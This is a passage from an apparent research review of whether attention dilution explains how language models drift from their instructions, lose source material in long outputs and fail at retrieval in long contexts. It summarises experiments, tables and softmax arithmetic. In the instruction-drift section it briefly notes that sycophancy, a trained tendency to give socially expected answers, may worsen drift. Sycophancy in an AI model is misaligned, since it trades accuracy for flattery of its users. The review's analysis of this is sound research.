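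$$\widehat S=\frac{1}{d\,n(n-1)}\sum_{a\ne b}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{\Delta_k^{(a)}\Delta_k^{(b)}}{\sigma_k^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of continuations, $d$ is the number of entries in the hidden state, and $\Delta_k^{(a)}$ is entry $k$ of the offset after continuation $a$. $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of entry $k$ of the hidden state (not of the offset) across continuations in the first window, pooled over both prompts. The size of the offset is $\sqrt{\widehat S}$, so $\widehat S$ falls as $t^{-2\alpha}$, and fitting $\widehat S$ itself would give twice the exponent.

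Variation in the hidden states between continuations can hide the prompt, so comparing the offset with this variation also helps. In Pythia the variation stayed about constant, so $\alpha$ alone described how quickly the prompt became unreadable. In untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B the variation grew with length, and the prompt became unreadable faster than one would expect from $\alpha$.

As a worked example, suppose that the offset is 4.0 at $t=64$ and 1.0 at $t=640$. Then

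$$\alpha=\frac{\ln(4.0/1.0)}{\ln(640/64)}=\frac{1.386}{2.303}\approx0.60 .$$

An exponential curve also fits these two points exactly, so they can't show whether the decay follows a power law. At $t=1{,}280$, this power law predicts an offset of 0.66, while the exponential predicts 0.21.

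## Do models lose their instructions or source material during long outputs?

Long outputs become less faithful to their instructions and sources, even in recent models, and attention to the early input usually falls at the same time. However, this dilution is at most part of the explanation. The best experiments keep the length of the earlier output fixed and change its content, and in these a model's own earlier mistakes often do more harm than the length of the text.

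### Instruction drift in conversations

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot exchange messages for eight rounds. Each copy had its own *system prompt*, an instruction placed before the conversation, such as "Always reply in French." To measure how well a copy still followed its instruction at a given round, they replaced the latest message to it with a test question and scored the answer with a short program. For the French instruction, the score was a language detector's estimate of the probability that the answer was in French.

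In 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the copy being tested followed its system prompt less and less as the conversation went on, which Li and colleagues call *instruction drift*. It also began to follow the other copy's system prompt, which it could infer only from that copy's messages, so imitation could explain some of the drift. The drift did not depend on the other copy having a system prompt, but even without one, that copy's ordinary English messages could still encourage replies in English.

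To look for a cause, they measured attention to the system prompt in one of the 1,024 heads of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. Over 12 conversations, attention to the prompt dropped sharply between turns but stayed almost flat within each turn, so writing a long answer took little attention away from the prompt, at least in this head. This doesn't fit simple dilution, in which every new token lowers the prompt's share, whoever wrote it.

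Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They prove that, in a simplified transformer, the vectors of the model's own tokens stay close to a narrow cone containing the system prompt's vectors, while a user's messages can widen the cone. The proof is about the directions of these vectors and doesn't derive attention weights from them.

Their remedy, *split-softmax*, raises attention to the system prompt without retraining the model. If the prompt's share of a query's attention is $\pi$, the method changes it to

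$$\pi' = \pi^k, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1,$$

and scales down the other weights so that the total stays at one. With $k=0.5$, a share of 10% becomes 32% and a share of 1% becomes 10%. The relative boost is therefore largest where the prompt has the least attention.

Split-softmax made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its instructions more consistently but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For the same loss of accuracy, it matched or beat two alternatives: repeating the system prompt before user messages, and classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the predictions. When split-softmax and repetition were set to reduce accuracy by about the same amount, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better later.

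This intervention on attention improved adherence but, like the similar test by Yang and colleagues, it doesn't show that lost attention caused the drift. More than two years later, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still describes attention decay as a hypothesis. It adds that sycophancy, a trained tendency to give socially expected answers, may make drift worse.

Drift can also begin too early for dilution to be a likely cause. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B exceeded a word limit in its second and third replies as the user's requests increasingly conflicted with the original instructions. GPT-4.1 kept to the limit throughout. Llama complied again after a reminder in the fourth turn.

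### Copying data from a chart

In a conversation, both the user's messages and the model's own text compete with the instruction for attention. Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026), in *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, avoided intervening user messages by having models list a chart's data points in one long answer, where every point can be checked against the image. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and a version of Gemma fine-tuned on 22,285 charts.

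On scatter plots from biomedical papers, precision (the share of points the model wrote that lay close to a real one) fell between the first and last quarters of the output in every model. It fell from 61.4% to 49.1% in GPT-5.6 Luna and from 50.3% to 27.9% in Qwen3.8 Flash. Human annotators had not marked every point in these charts, so some correct points were counted as wrong. Correcting for this left declines of 5 to 14 percentage points. Precision also fell by about 5 to 10 percentage points on synthetic charts, for which the complete data were available.

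The models wrote from left to right, so the last points might simply have been harder to read. To test this, Goel and colleagues mirrored synthetic charts, so that content written late for one version was written early for the other. On charts with a single data series, precision was 5.8 to 23.9 percentage points lower when the models wrote the same content late. GPT-5.6 Luna could also follow an instruction to write from right to left. When it did, the decline from the left to the right of the chart shrank from 5.1 to 0.8 percentage points, after correction for missing annotations.

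These interventions are good evidence that a point's position in the output affects its accuracy. They don't show that dilution is the cause, because a later point also comes after more of the model's own mistakes, which could also lower its accuracy.

Goel and colleagues measured attention only in the fine-tuned model. As the output grew, attention to the image fell and attention to generated text rose in all 50 real charts they examined. The image's share of the attention to the prompt (the image and the written instructions) fell in 38 of the 50.

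Dilution alone lowers the weights of all prompt tokens by the same factor, so it would not change the image's share of the prompt's attention. Suppose the image gets 30% of the total attention and the written instructions get 10%, so the image has three quarters of the prompt's attention. If a longer output halves both, to 15% and 5%, the image still has three quarters. For this share to fall, something else has to change, such as how well the queries match the image. The share fell in 38 of the 50 charts, compared with the roughly 25 one would expect if rises and falls were equally likely.

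This reasoning is exact only for a single head whose scores for the prompt tokens stay fixed, but Goel and colleagues averaged over heads. If attention shifts to generated text faster in the heads that attend to the image than in those that attend to the instructions, the average share can fall even though the share in each head stays constant.

Some outputs also broke down abruptly into copied series, regular grids or evenly spaced numbers, which the study calls *collapse*. This happened in 10.4% of GPT-5.6 Luna's outputs for real scatter plots and 62.6% of the fine-tuned model's. In the fine-tuned model, the median collapse began within the first 8% of the points. That is only about 640 tokens into an output at the model's 8,000-token limit, which is early for an effect of length.

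On synthetic scatter plots, attention to the image was 5.8 percentage points lower just after a collapse began than just before, and attention to generated text was 7.3 points higher. The shift occurred in 22 of 24 charts. The comparison covers only 50 data points, so gradual dilution can explain only part of the shift. But a model that has started to copy an earlier series must attend to that series, so the shift could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

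Attention to the image also did not reliably distinguish individual errors from correct points, since at the same position in the output, the average differed by only about 0.1 percentage points between the two. All these attention results are correlations because the study did not change the model's attention.

### Attention to images during reasoning

Jian and colleagues found that attention to an image falls during reasoning, and other studies have tested whether this does any harm. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five tests of perception. This comparison alone can't isolate the effect of output length, because the extra training could also have weakened perception.

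Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore also changed the length of the reasoning within each model. One method shifted the hidden states along the average difference between long and short reasoning. Accuracy typically rose with length and then fell, peaking at shorter lengths on perception tests than on reasoning tests. Shifting the hidden states may change other things besides length.

In Liu, Xu and colleagues' attention maps, longer reasoning was associated with less attention to the image and more to the written instruction. Dilution would have lowered both, so it can't be the whole explanation. The result suggests that text instructions need not lose attention during long reasoning. The researchers did not manipulate attention, so the link between attention and hallucination remains a correlation.

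Losing attention to the image may be harmless if the model has already extracted the information it needs. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) found that attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined in eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. To test whether the image was still needed, they removed its stored keys and values after a fixed number of generated tokens, leaving only the text and the hidden states already computed for it.

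These are the accuracies, in percent, for some of the Qwen3-VL models:

| Test and model size | Image kept | Deleted after 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 | Prompt tokens removed at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath, 8B | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 11.1% |
| LogicVista, 32B | 51.6 | 27.9 | 35.5 | 46.0 | 37.5% |
| MMStar, 8B | 68.0 | 64.2 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 5.5% |
| HallusionBench, 8B | 73.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 1.3% |

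Across all models and tests, deleting the image after 200 tokens usually lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less, but many answers had ended by then. The last column averages over all answers, counting as zero any that ended before the deletion or became longer because of it. The 1.3% for HallusionBench means that the deletion rarely took effect as intended, so the unchanged accuracy provides little information about long reasoning.

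On LogicVista, the deletion took effect much more often, and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 5.6 percentage points. For InternVL-3.5-4B on WeMath, the deletion removed 29.8% of prompt tokens on average, but accuracy fell only from 67.8% to 67.0%. A model can therefore often, but not always, finish its reasoning without further access to the image. Chart extraction is harder to finish this way because each new data point appears only in the image.

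### "Cognitive fatigue"

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, proposed a warning signal for outputs that are getting worse. Their "Fatigue Index" combines three measurements:

- how little attention the last layer pays to the start of the prompt (weight 0.40)
- how far the entropy of the next-token probabilities lies outside a normal range (0.35)
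- how far the hidden state has moved from its value at the last prompt token (0.25).

The study covered nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, but most of the results come from OPT-2.7B, which wrote 27,405 texts of up to 120 tokens. The index rose as the model wrote, and texts with a higher index were more repetitive (rank correlation 0.82 to 0.86). The rise with length is partly built into the index, because any fall in attention to the prompt increases it.

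Marwah and colleagues also tested how well each measurement identified the most repetitive quarter of texts in one dataset, using a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The full index scored 0.976, entropy alone 0.954, and low attention to the prompt 0.307.

A score this far below 0.5 means that the most repetitive texts tended to have more attention on the prompt than other texts did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if dilution caused the repetition. An attention sink may have affected the result, because the measurement included the first token. These are also only correlations in short texts, and repetition is only one way for an output to fail.

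### Mistakes that models carry forward

A better test of dilution keeps the length of the earlier output fixed and changes its content. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it needed this early input throughout. The researchers wrote the earlier answers themselves and chose what share of them were wrong.

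When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, remained nearly perfect. But when Sinha and colleagues put more mistakes into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell even in these large models. The mistakes did not reduce accuracy in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

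In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the rules of a bookkeeping task once and then 400 records, one at a time. For each record, the model had to update a counter, add two numbers, copy a code and report whether the code had appeared before. In 20 runs, the model never miscounted, and errors in copying and adding did not clearly increase.

The model's error rate in recognising repeated codes did rise after step 200, from 0.0019 to 0.011 per step. The extra errors were false alarms, which rose from 1 before step 200 to 39 after it, and missed repeats of codes from 150 or more steps earlier. The model did not miss more repeats of codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. It still followed most of its rules for 400 steps, probably helped by its earlier answers, which were examples of how to apply the rules.

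The same reliance on earlier answers can preserve a mistake. Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's answers, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number. With a reminder of the correct count before every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

The chart study provides similar evidence. In the fine-tuned model's own output, precision fell from 51.3% in the first 50 points to 34.5% in points 100 to 199. Goel and colleagues also had this model continue from prewritten correct answers containing 20 to 200 points. Precision on the next 50 points did not change significantly with the length of the prewritten answer (p = 0.71).

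Dilution alone should cause a fall in both cases, because 200 correct points compete with the image for attention much as 200 incorrect ones do. But the test could have missed a small effect. Correct points may also help the model, which would hide some of the harm from dilution.

Carried-over mistakes are also common in more realistic work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) classified errors in long data-analysis sessions. Problems specific to long sessions accounted for 52% of failures in GPT-5.4 and 69% in Kimi-K2.6. The largest group was steps that were correct in themselves but used a wrong result from an earlier step. Failures to recall earlier information were less common. The study did not use interventions to confirm what caused the errors.

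### Premature answers in conversation

A model can also go wrong by answering before it has all the information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the complete instruction at once. Models kept 95% of their original performance when all the pieces came in a single message, so the wording of the pieces accounts for little of the drop.

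The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, so it did not require a long context. Laban and colleagues found that models often filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed a complete solution too early, and then relied too heavily on it.

They also tried restating all the requirements in one last message, which placed them just before the final answer:

| Model | Revealed piece by piece | With a final restatement | Complete instruction at once |
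|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 66.5 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 93.0 |

Restating the requirements recovered only about half of the loss. Distance from the requirements can't explain the other half, because they were the most recent text. The earlier, premature answers were still in the context and are a more likely cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the drop to a gap between what users express and what models understand. Using a second model to rewrite ambiguous messages as explicit instructions reduced the drop.

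Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of earlier answers directly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using the same kind of conversation with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. After each conversation, they replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. In 264 conversations, the average score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word to match each original reply's word count, the score rose by 0.068.

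This suggests that the content of the replies did the harm, not their length. The control is imperfect because it matched word counts instead of token counts. A string of identical words may also receive lower attention scores than a real answer, so equal length doesn't guarantee equal dilution.

Removing earlier replies raised scores by an average of only 0.027 across all 2,973 conversations. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software functions but fell by 0.133 on coding, where an earlier draft may be useful.

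Li, Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score. Some of these improvements came from chance variation between runs, but in a smaller test with Qwen3-14B, the edited conversations scored 0.085 higher on average than reruns without the edit. A reply's distance from the end had almost no correlation with its effect (−0.005). In Qwen3-14B, the attention a reply received did not distinguish harmful replies from those whose removal changed nothing.

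*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models often did as well on real conversations when one-sentence summaries replaced their earlier replies. Keeping only the latest exchange worked about as well in many cases, partly because 36.4% of user messages made sense on their own. Both changes shortened the context and removed mistakes, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

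### Too little training on long outputs

Li, Liu and colleagues ultimately blame instruction drift on training, which at the time consisted mostly of continuing texts and answering single messages, but they did not test this. In the chart study, fine-tuning on thousands of charts did not prevent the decline. However, standard fine-tuning does not remove exposure bias, because the model still continues only correct answers during training. This could explain why the fine-tuned model got worse during its own output but not noticeably worse after a long correct history.

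Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on text it has written itself, may be why the reasoning models could ignore earlier mistakes. It may also have helped that these models no longer had their earlier reasoning in the context and worked out each turn afresh. None of these studies tested the effect of training directly, which would require training otherwise identical models on short and long outputs.

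## Do retrieval failures in long contexts come from dilution?

Dilution probably causes some retrieval failures in long contexts, mainly when the added text resembles the passage the model needs. Thousands of tokens of random numbers or repeated sentences often have little effect on accuracy, while a small amount of text on the same subject can lower it sharply. But the evidence linking these errors to lost attention is mostly correlational, and length may also reduce accuracy in other ways.

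### Why longer tests can't identify the cause

The simplest retrieval test, called a needle in a haystack, hides one fact in a long irrelevant text and asks the model for it. *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023), showed that models use information at the start or end of a text better than information in the middle. RULER (2024), a harder and more varied set of tests, found that models could use far less text than advertised. NoLiMa (2025) removed the words shared by the question and the evidence, and accuracy then fell faster with length. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested 18 leading models and named the decline "context rot".

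Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that these studies changed length and content together. A longer text has more tokens to share the attention, but it usually also has more passages that resemble the right one. It can put the evidence further from the question and may exceed the lengths common in training. Any of these could lower accuracy. Dilution predicts the NoLiMa result, because a question that shares no words with the evidence should give that evidence a smaller score margin, which added tokens outweigh at a shorter length. But the model also has to make a harder inference, which could become less reliable in long texts for other reasons.

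Frontier models now do very well on some of these tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026, the model scored 100% on MRCR v2 at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to 1 million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8%. In this version of the test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, such as for a poem about the same animal, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them. A model can evidently retrieve the right reply at these lengths even when seven similar ones compete strongly with it.

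Tasks with several steps remain harder. Agentpedia, a secondary source, quotes results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 on GraphWalks, where the context is a long list of links between points. With a million tokens, the model scored 97.5 out of 100 at finding the points that link directly to a given one. At breadth-first search, which follows links outward step by step, it scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. Context length alone can't explain the gap between 97.5 and 79.4, because it was about the same for both tasks.

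Scores like these don't show whether the model kept attending to the right passage. A reasoning model can also copy candidate passages before answering, which puts the evidence near the end of the text. To find the cause of a failure, researchers have to vary length and content separately, and so far they have done this mostly with small models.

### Hiding the added text

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that longer contexts hurt performance even when a model can find everything it needs. They placed the evidence first, then up to 30,000 tokens of filler, then the question, which resembles an early input followed by a long continuation. The tasks were school maths, multiple-choice questions, programming, and adding three numbers from a list of 50.

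To test retrieval separately, the researchers asked the models to copy out the evidence and the question. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B copied both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, yet its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. This result alone is compatible with dilution, because a model that can copy a passage on request may still attend to it too little while solving a problem.

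Du and colleagues therefore hid the filler from attention but left the evidence and the question at their original positions. Hidden tokens have an attention weight of zero, so they can't take any attention from the evidence. Accuracy still fell:

| Task | Llama, no filler | 7,500 hidden tokens | 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral, no filler | 7,500 hidden tokens | 30,000 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
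| Adding variables | 97.0 | −35.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −11.0 | −34.0 |
| School maths | 86.1 | −3.3 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −4.8 | −15.1 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 | −15.9 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −7.5 | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3 | −22.0 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −8.5 | −7.9 |

(Accuracy in percent without filler, then the change in percentage points.)

Every loss at 30,000 tokens was at least 7.9 points. If length caused these losses, the mechanism can't be dilution, because the distance between the question and the evidence changed but the number of tokens sharing the attention did not. In the earlier formula, distance can lower the score margin $m$ while the token count $i$ stays the same. Du and colleagues suspect that models learn a positional bias during training.

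Liu questions whether hiding tokens is a fair way to test the effect of length. Each context in Liu's experiments contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about the code. With 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence around the statement, Qwen2.5-1.5B had an accuracy of 0.96 to 0.99. Accuracy was 0.48 to 0.54 when Liu hid the same filler from attention without changing the token positions.

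Liu's explanation is that hiding the filler leaves a gap of thousands of positions between neighbouring visible tokens, and such gaps never occur in training. Hiding the filler also stops information from passing through those tokens, which might explain part of the loss, but neither study tested this.

Liu also repeated the original experiment on multiple-choice questions. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 11 to 18 points lower, so the loss is real. But Liu compared hidden with visible neutral filler on these questions only up to 4,096 tokens, so the results don't show how visible filler would affect scores at 30,000. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible filler and 53.9% with hidden filler. These scores are consistent with a modest effect of length on reasoning.

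Du and colleagues based a second argument on visible whitespace. When they put 30,000 blank tokens before the evidence and the question directly after it, accuracy fell by up to 20 points in Llama and 17 in Mistral. Distance can't explain the drop, because the evidence and question stayed equally far apart. Dilution could, because the blanks were visible to the model. But whitespace may be an unusually harmful filler. In Liu's test, 4,096 tokens of it lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on multiple-choice questions to 36.0%, a much larger drop than other neutral text caused.

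Whitespace mostly reduced accuracy less in commercial models. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school maths and none on adding variables, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on maths. The only very large drop was in a Claude model, from 82.2% to 14.6% on multiple-choice questions. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably failed to answer in the expected form.

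Du and colleagues also avoided much of the loss by having Mistral copy out the relevant text and then solve the problem from the copy alone. On maths problems with 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method is useful in practice, but it removes the filler, the distance and the extra length together, so the improvement doesn't show how much each one contributed to the loss.

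### Neutral text and competing text

To test competition, researchers can keep the length fixed and change what fills the context. *The First Drop of Ink* did this with questions whose answers appear in one Wikipedia passage. Other passages, in random order, filled the rest of the context. Easy filler repeated a few sentences about grass and sky. *Hard distractors* were passages that a keyword search had matched to the question, after a language model removed any that contained the answer.

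These are the accuracies, averaged over the study's four sets of questions:

| Model | Easy filler, 4K tokens | Easy filler, 128K | 10% hard distractors, 128K | Only hard distractors, 4K | Only hard distractors, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.4 | 59.1 | 33.4 | 56.9 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.5 | 75.9 | 42.1 | 74.6 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1 | 86.3 | 70.5 | 82.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94.6 | 94.8 | 87.5 | 89.8 | 78.4 |

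At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 16 points lower when a tenth of the filler was hard, and only another 5 points lower when all of it was. In the other two small models, the first tenth also reduced the score more than all the rest did. In the 80-billion-parameter model, the two steps reduced the score by about the same amount.

Length and competition also reinforced each other. Lengthening the context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 6 points with easy filler and 16 with hard distractors. This fits dilution, since a longer context of hard distractors contains many more strong competitors for attention.

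However, easy filler lowered the smallest model's score by 19 points at 128,000 tokens, while the largest model's score did not drop. Size may not be the only reason for this difference, because most layers of Qwen3-Next use linear attention instead of softmax attention.

Softmax arithmetic can explain why the first hard distractors matter most. Suppose that the right passage has $N$ tokens, and that the context also contains $n_e$ easy tokens and $n_h$ hard ones. If the right passage scores higher than these by margins of $m_e$ and $m_h$, its share of the attention is

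$$A=\frac{N}{N+n_e e^{-m_e}+n_h e^{-m_h}}.$$

(The paper's own formula has 1 in place of $N$, which treats the passage as a single token.)

*The First Drop of Ink* measured both margins in Llama-3.1-8B, in the 1% to 2% of heads that score the right passage highest. The margin was about 7 to 10 over easy filler and 2 to 3 over hard distractors. The two margins differed by 5.83 on average, so one hard token takes about as much attention as 340 easy ones.

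If a 125-token passage has a margin of 8.5 over easy tokens and 2.5 over hard ones, it would get 83% of the attention among 128,000 easy tokens. It would get 10% if a tenth of those tokens were hard, and about 1% if all of them were. Most of the drop comes from making the first tenth hard, and the accuracies follow the same pattern.

The paper also has an illustration with 100 distractor documents, in which attention on the right document falls by 76 percentage points, from 97% to 21%, when ten of the distractors are hard. These figures appear to be calculated rather than measured, using assumed scores of 9 for the right document, 8 for hard distractors and 1 for easy ones.

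The arithmetic explains the shape of the decline better than its size. Llama-3.1-8B answered about two thirds of the questions at an attention share of about 1%, where one might expect it to fail almost always. The average margin may understate the attention on the few tokens that state the answer. The model may also know some answers without finding the passage, since the questions come from public collections of general knowledge.

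Another experiment in the same study fits the account poorly. It had two series of tests, both starting with contexts of 131,000 tokens. In the first, hard distractors made up 20% of the context, and the researchers gradually removed random Wikipedia passages, so the amount of hard text stayed at about 26,000 tokens. In the second, hard distractors made up 80% of the context, and the researchers removed those instead, cutting the hard text from about 105,000 tokens to 21,000. When the contexts had shrunk to 47,000 tokens, accuracy had risen by nearly the same amount in both series.

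The paper concludes that most of the benefit of filtering came from the shorter context. Removing random passages helped more than it should have if hard distractors took almost all the attention. Removing hard distractors had a clear extra benefit only in the last step, when almost none were left.

One possible reason is that ordinary text competes more with the evidence for attention than a repeated sentence does. The study measured margins only over the repeated sentences. On one set of trivia questions at 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.0% with repeated sentences and 42.5% with random Wikipedia passages, none of them chosen to be misleading. Liu's neutral fillers were also much more uniform than normal prose. The finding that added length does little harm may therefore hold only for filler that a model can easily distinguish from the evidence.

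### Does lost attention explain the errors?

Liu measured attention and errors in the same trials, using five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The competing text consisted of statements in the same form as the evidence, with nouns drawn at random from a list of 51 and other codes. If $p_{\text{short}}$ is the probability of the correct code with no added text and $p_{\text{long}}$ the probability with it, the loss is

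$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p_{\text{long}}}.$$

These are the median losses for Qwen2.5-1.5B with 32,000 tokens of text:

| Added text | Loss | Probability of the correct code, relative to the short context |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, visible | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| Random numbers, hidden | 1.20 | 30% |
| Competing statements | 4.76 | 0.9% |

Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy was 0.96 to 1.00 with neutral filler and 0.11 to 0.21 with competing statements. Three of the other four models were also almost perfectly accurate with neutral filler, up to 4,000 tokens. The fourth, OLMo-2-1B, had already fallen to 0.91 at 2,048 tokens.

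Statements that gave a different code for the same noun caused nearly all of the damage to retrieval. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the average loss was 0.02 to 0.34 without any such statement and 1.38 to 3.24 with at least one. Adding as many as five statements about other nouns made almost no difference.

When a context gives two codes for the river in identical wording, the result is harder to interpret as a retrieval failure, because nothing in the text shows which code is right. With $k$ rival codes, a perfect reader could only assign each code a probability of $1/(k+1)$, for a loss of $\ln(k+1)$. At 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B had an average loss of 1.37 with one rival, 2.48 with three and 3.26 with five. A perfect reader's losses would be 0.69, 1.39 and 1.79, about half as large.

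At 32,000 tokens, the context contained about 50 rivals on average. The perfect reader would lose about 3.9, compared with the model's median of 4.76, so most of the loss at that length could come from the contradiction alone. The accuracies don't quite fit this explanation, because guessing among 51 codes would be right only 2% of the time. Some cue may have favoured the original statement. Still, the drop in accuracy to 0.11 exaggerates how badly a model would do when the text supports only one answer.

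To test whether attention predicts the loss, Liu chose the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short context and averaged their attention mass on the evidence at the last token of the question. Across 126,473 trials with 512 to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of the inverse of this average, $\ln(1/a^*)$, explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model. The logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%, but the longest contexts were only four times as long as the shortest, which limited how much variance length could explain. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, attention explained about a third of the variance and length explained 2% to 3%.

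The contradictions alone could produce much of this correlation. If $k+1$ identical statements share the attention equally, $\ln(1/a^*)$ and the perfect reader's loss both rise by $\ln(k+1)$. Attention then predicts the loss, but restoring it would not help the model identify the right code unless someone chose which statement to boost. In contexts without a contradiction, $\ln(1/a^*)$ explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, though losses there were small, which left little to explain.

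Liu also found an apparent threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until attention on the evidence fell to about 0.35, roughly half its value in the short context, and then rose steeply. Such a threshold would explain how attention can fall a long way without causing errors. But a single rival with an equal score would also halve the attention on the evidence, and the model would then be equally likely to choose either code. The threshold may therefore mark a tie between answers rather than the minimum attention needed for retrieval. Liu did not change the attention in these trials and describes the evidence as predictive, not causal. All of the attention results come from one synthetic task.

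Competition can reduce accuracy even when the text contains one unambiguous answer. Liu cites a 2025 study by Wang and Sun in which the value of a key changed repeatedly and models had to report the latest one. Accuracy fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, towards zero.

*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) tracked attention on BABILong, a test that hides simple facts in background text. The question needed one supporting fact, which stayed the same while the background grew from nothing to 4,000 tokens. In all four models, the loss on the correct answer rose. The fact received less attention mass, and its tokens were less often among the 64 with the highest weights.

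The study also estimated how many of the most attended tokens a model needs to answer nearly as well as it does with the full text. This number tended to rise with the amount of background, so a model limited to its 64 most attended tokens would miss the fact more often in a longer text. This trend is better evidence for dilution than a contradiction between codes, but more background also changes distances and adds other possible distractions.

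A stronger test is to sharpen attention and see whether retrieval recovers. *The First Drop of Ink* divided all of Llama-3.1-8B's attention scores by 0.9, which should favour the highest-scoring passage. Accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors, probably because the rest of the network had adapted to the normal sharpness during training. But Hu and colleagues recovered much of the lost retrieval in a small model by sharpening attention only when the context exceeded its training length. Neither result establishes how much dilution contributes to retrieval failures at lengths a model has learned to handle.

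### From supplied text to a model's own output

In all of these experiments, researchers supplied the text that competed with the evidence. In a long answer, the model writes the competing text itself, usually about the same subject as the input, so this text may compete more like a hard distractor than like neutral filler.

The margins from Llama-3.1-8B give a rough idea of how much this could matter. For a 125-token source passage, the formula gives these shares of attention:

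| Text after the passage | Margin of 8.5, like easy filler | Margin of 2.5, like a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | over 99% | 60% |
| 10,000 tokens | 98% | 13% |

These numbers are only an illustration, because that study did not measure the margins on generated text. A retrieval test also ends with a question that names what the model should look for, whereas a model translating a text has to work out from its own output which part of the source it needs next. That could make the margin smaller in translation, except in heads that have learned to track the source.

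Generated text can also help by restating the evidence, so later tokens can attend to it in the output. Du and colleagues' copying method relies on this. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. If so, good performance over a long task doesn't necessarily mean that the model still attends to the original input.

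An incorrect restatement has the opposite effect because it competes with the evidence. In Liu's test on Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, a single competing code cut the probability of the correct code to about a quarter. Serval's bookkeeping task is a less clear example. Qwen3-8B carried a wrong count forward, but its instructions were to continue from its latest count.

Some tests, such as MRCR, use text that resembles a model's output. MRCR's competing passages are replies written by a language model, although not the one being tested. GPT-6 Astra's scores suggest that such text does not always prevent retrieval, at least when the request clearly specifies which reply to find.

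The chart experiment by Goel and colleagues more closely resembles a long answer. A long run of correct data points did no measurable harm in that experiment, so correct text on the same topic may compete for attention less than a misleading passage does, or may help enough to offset the competition.

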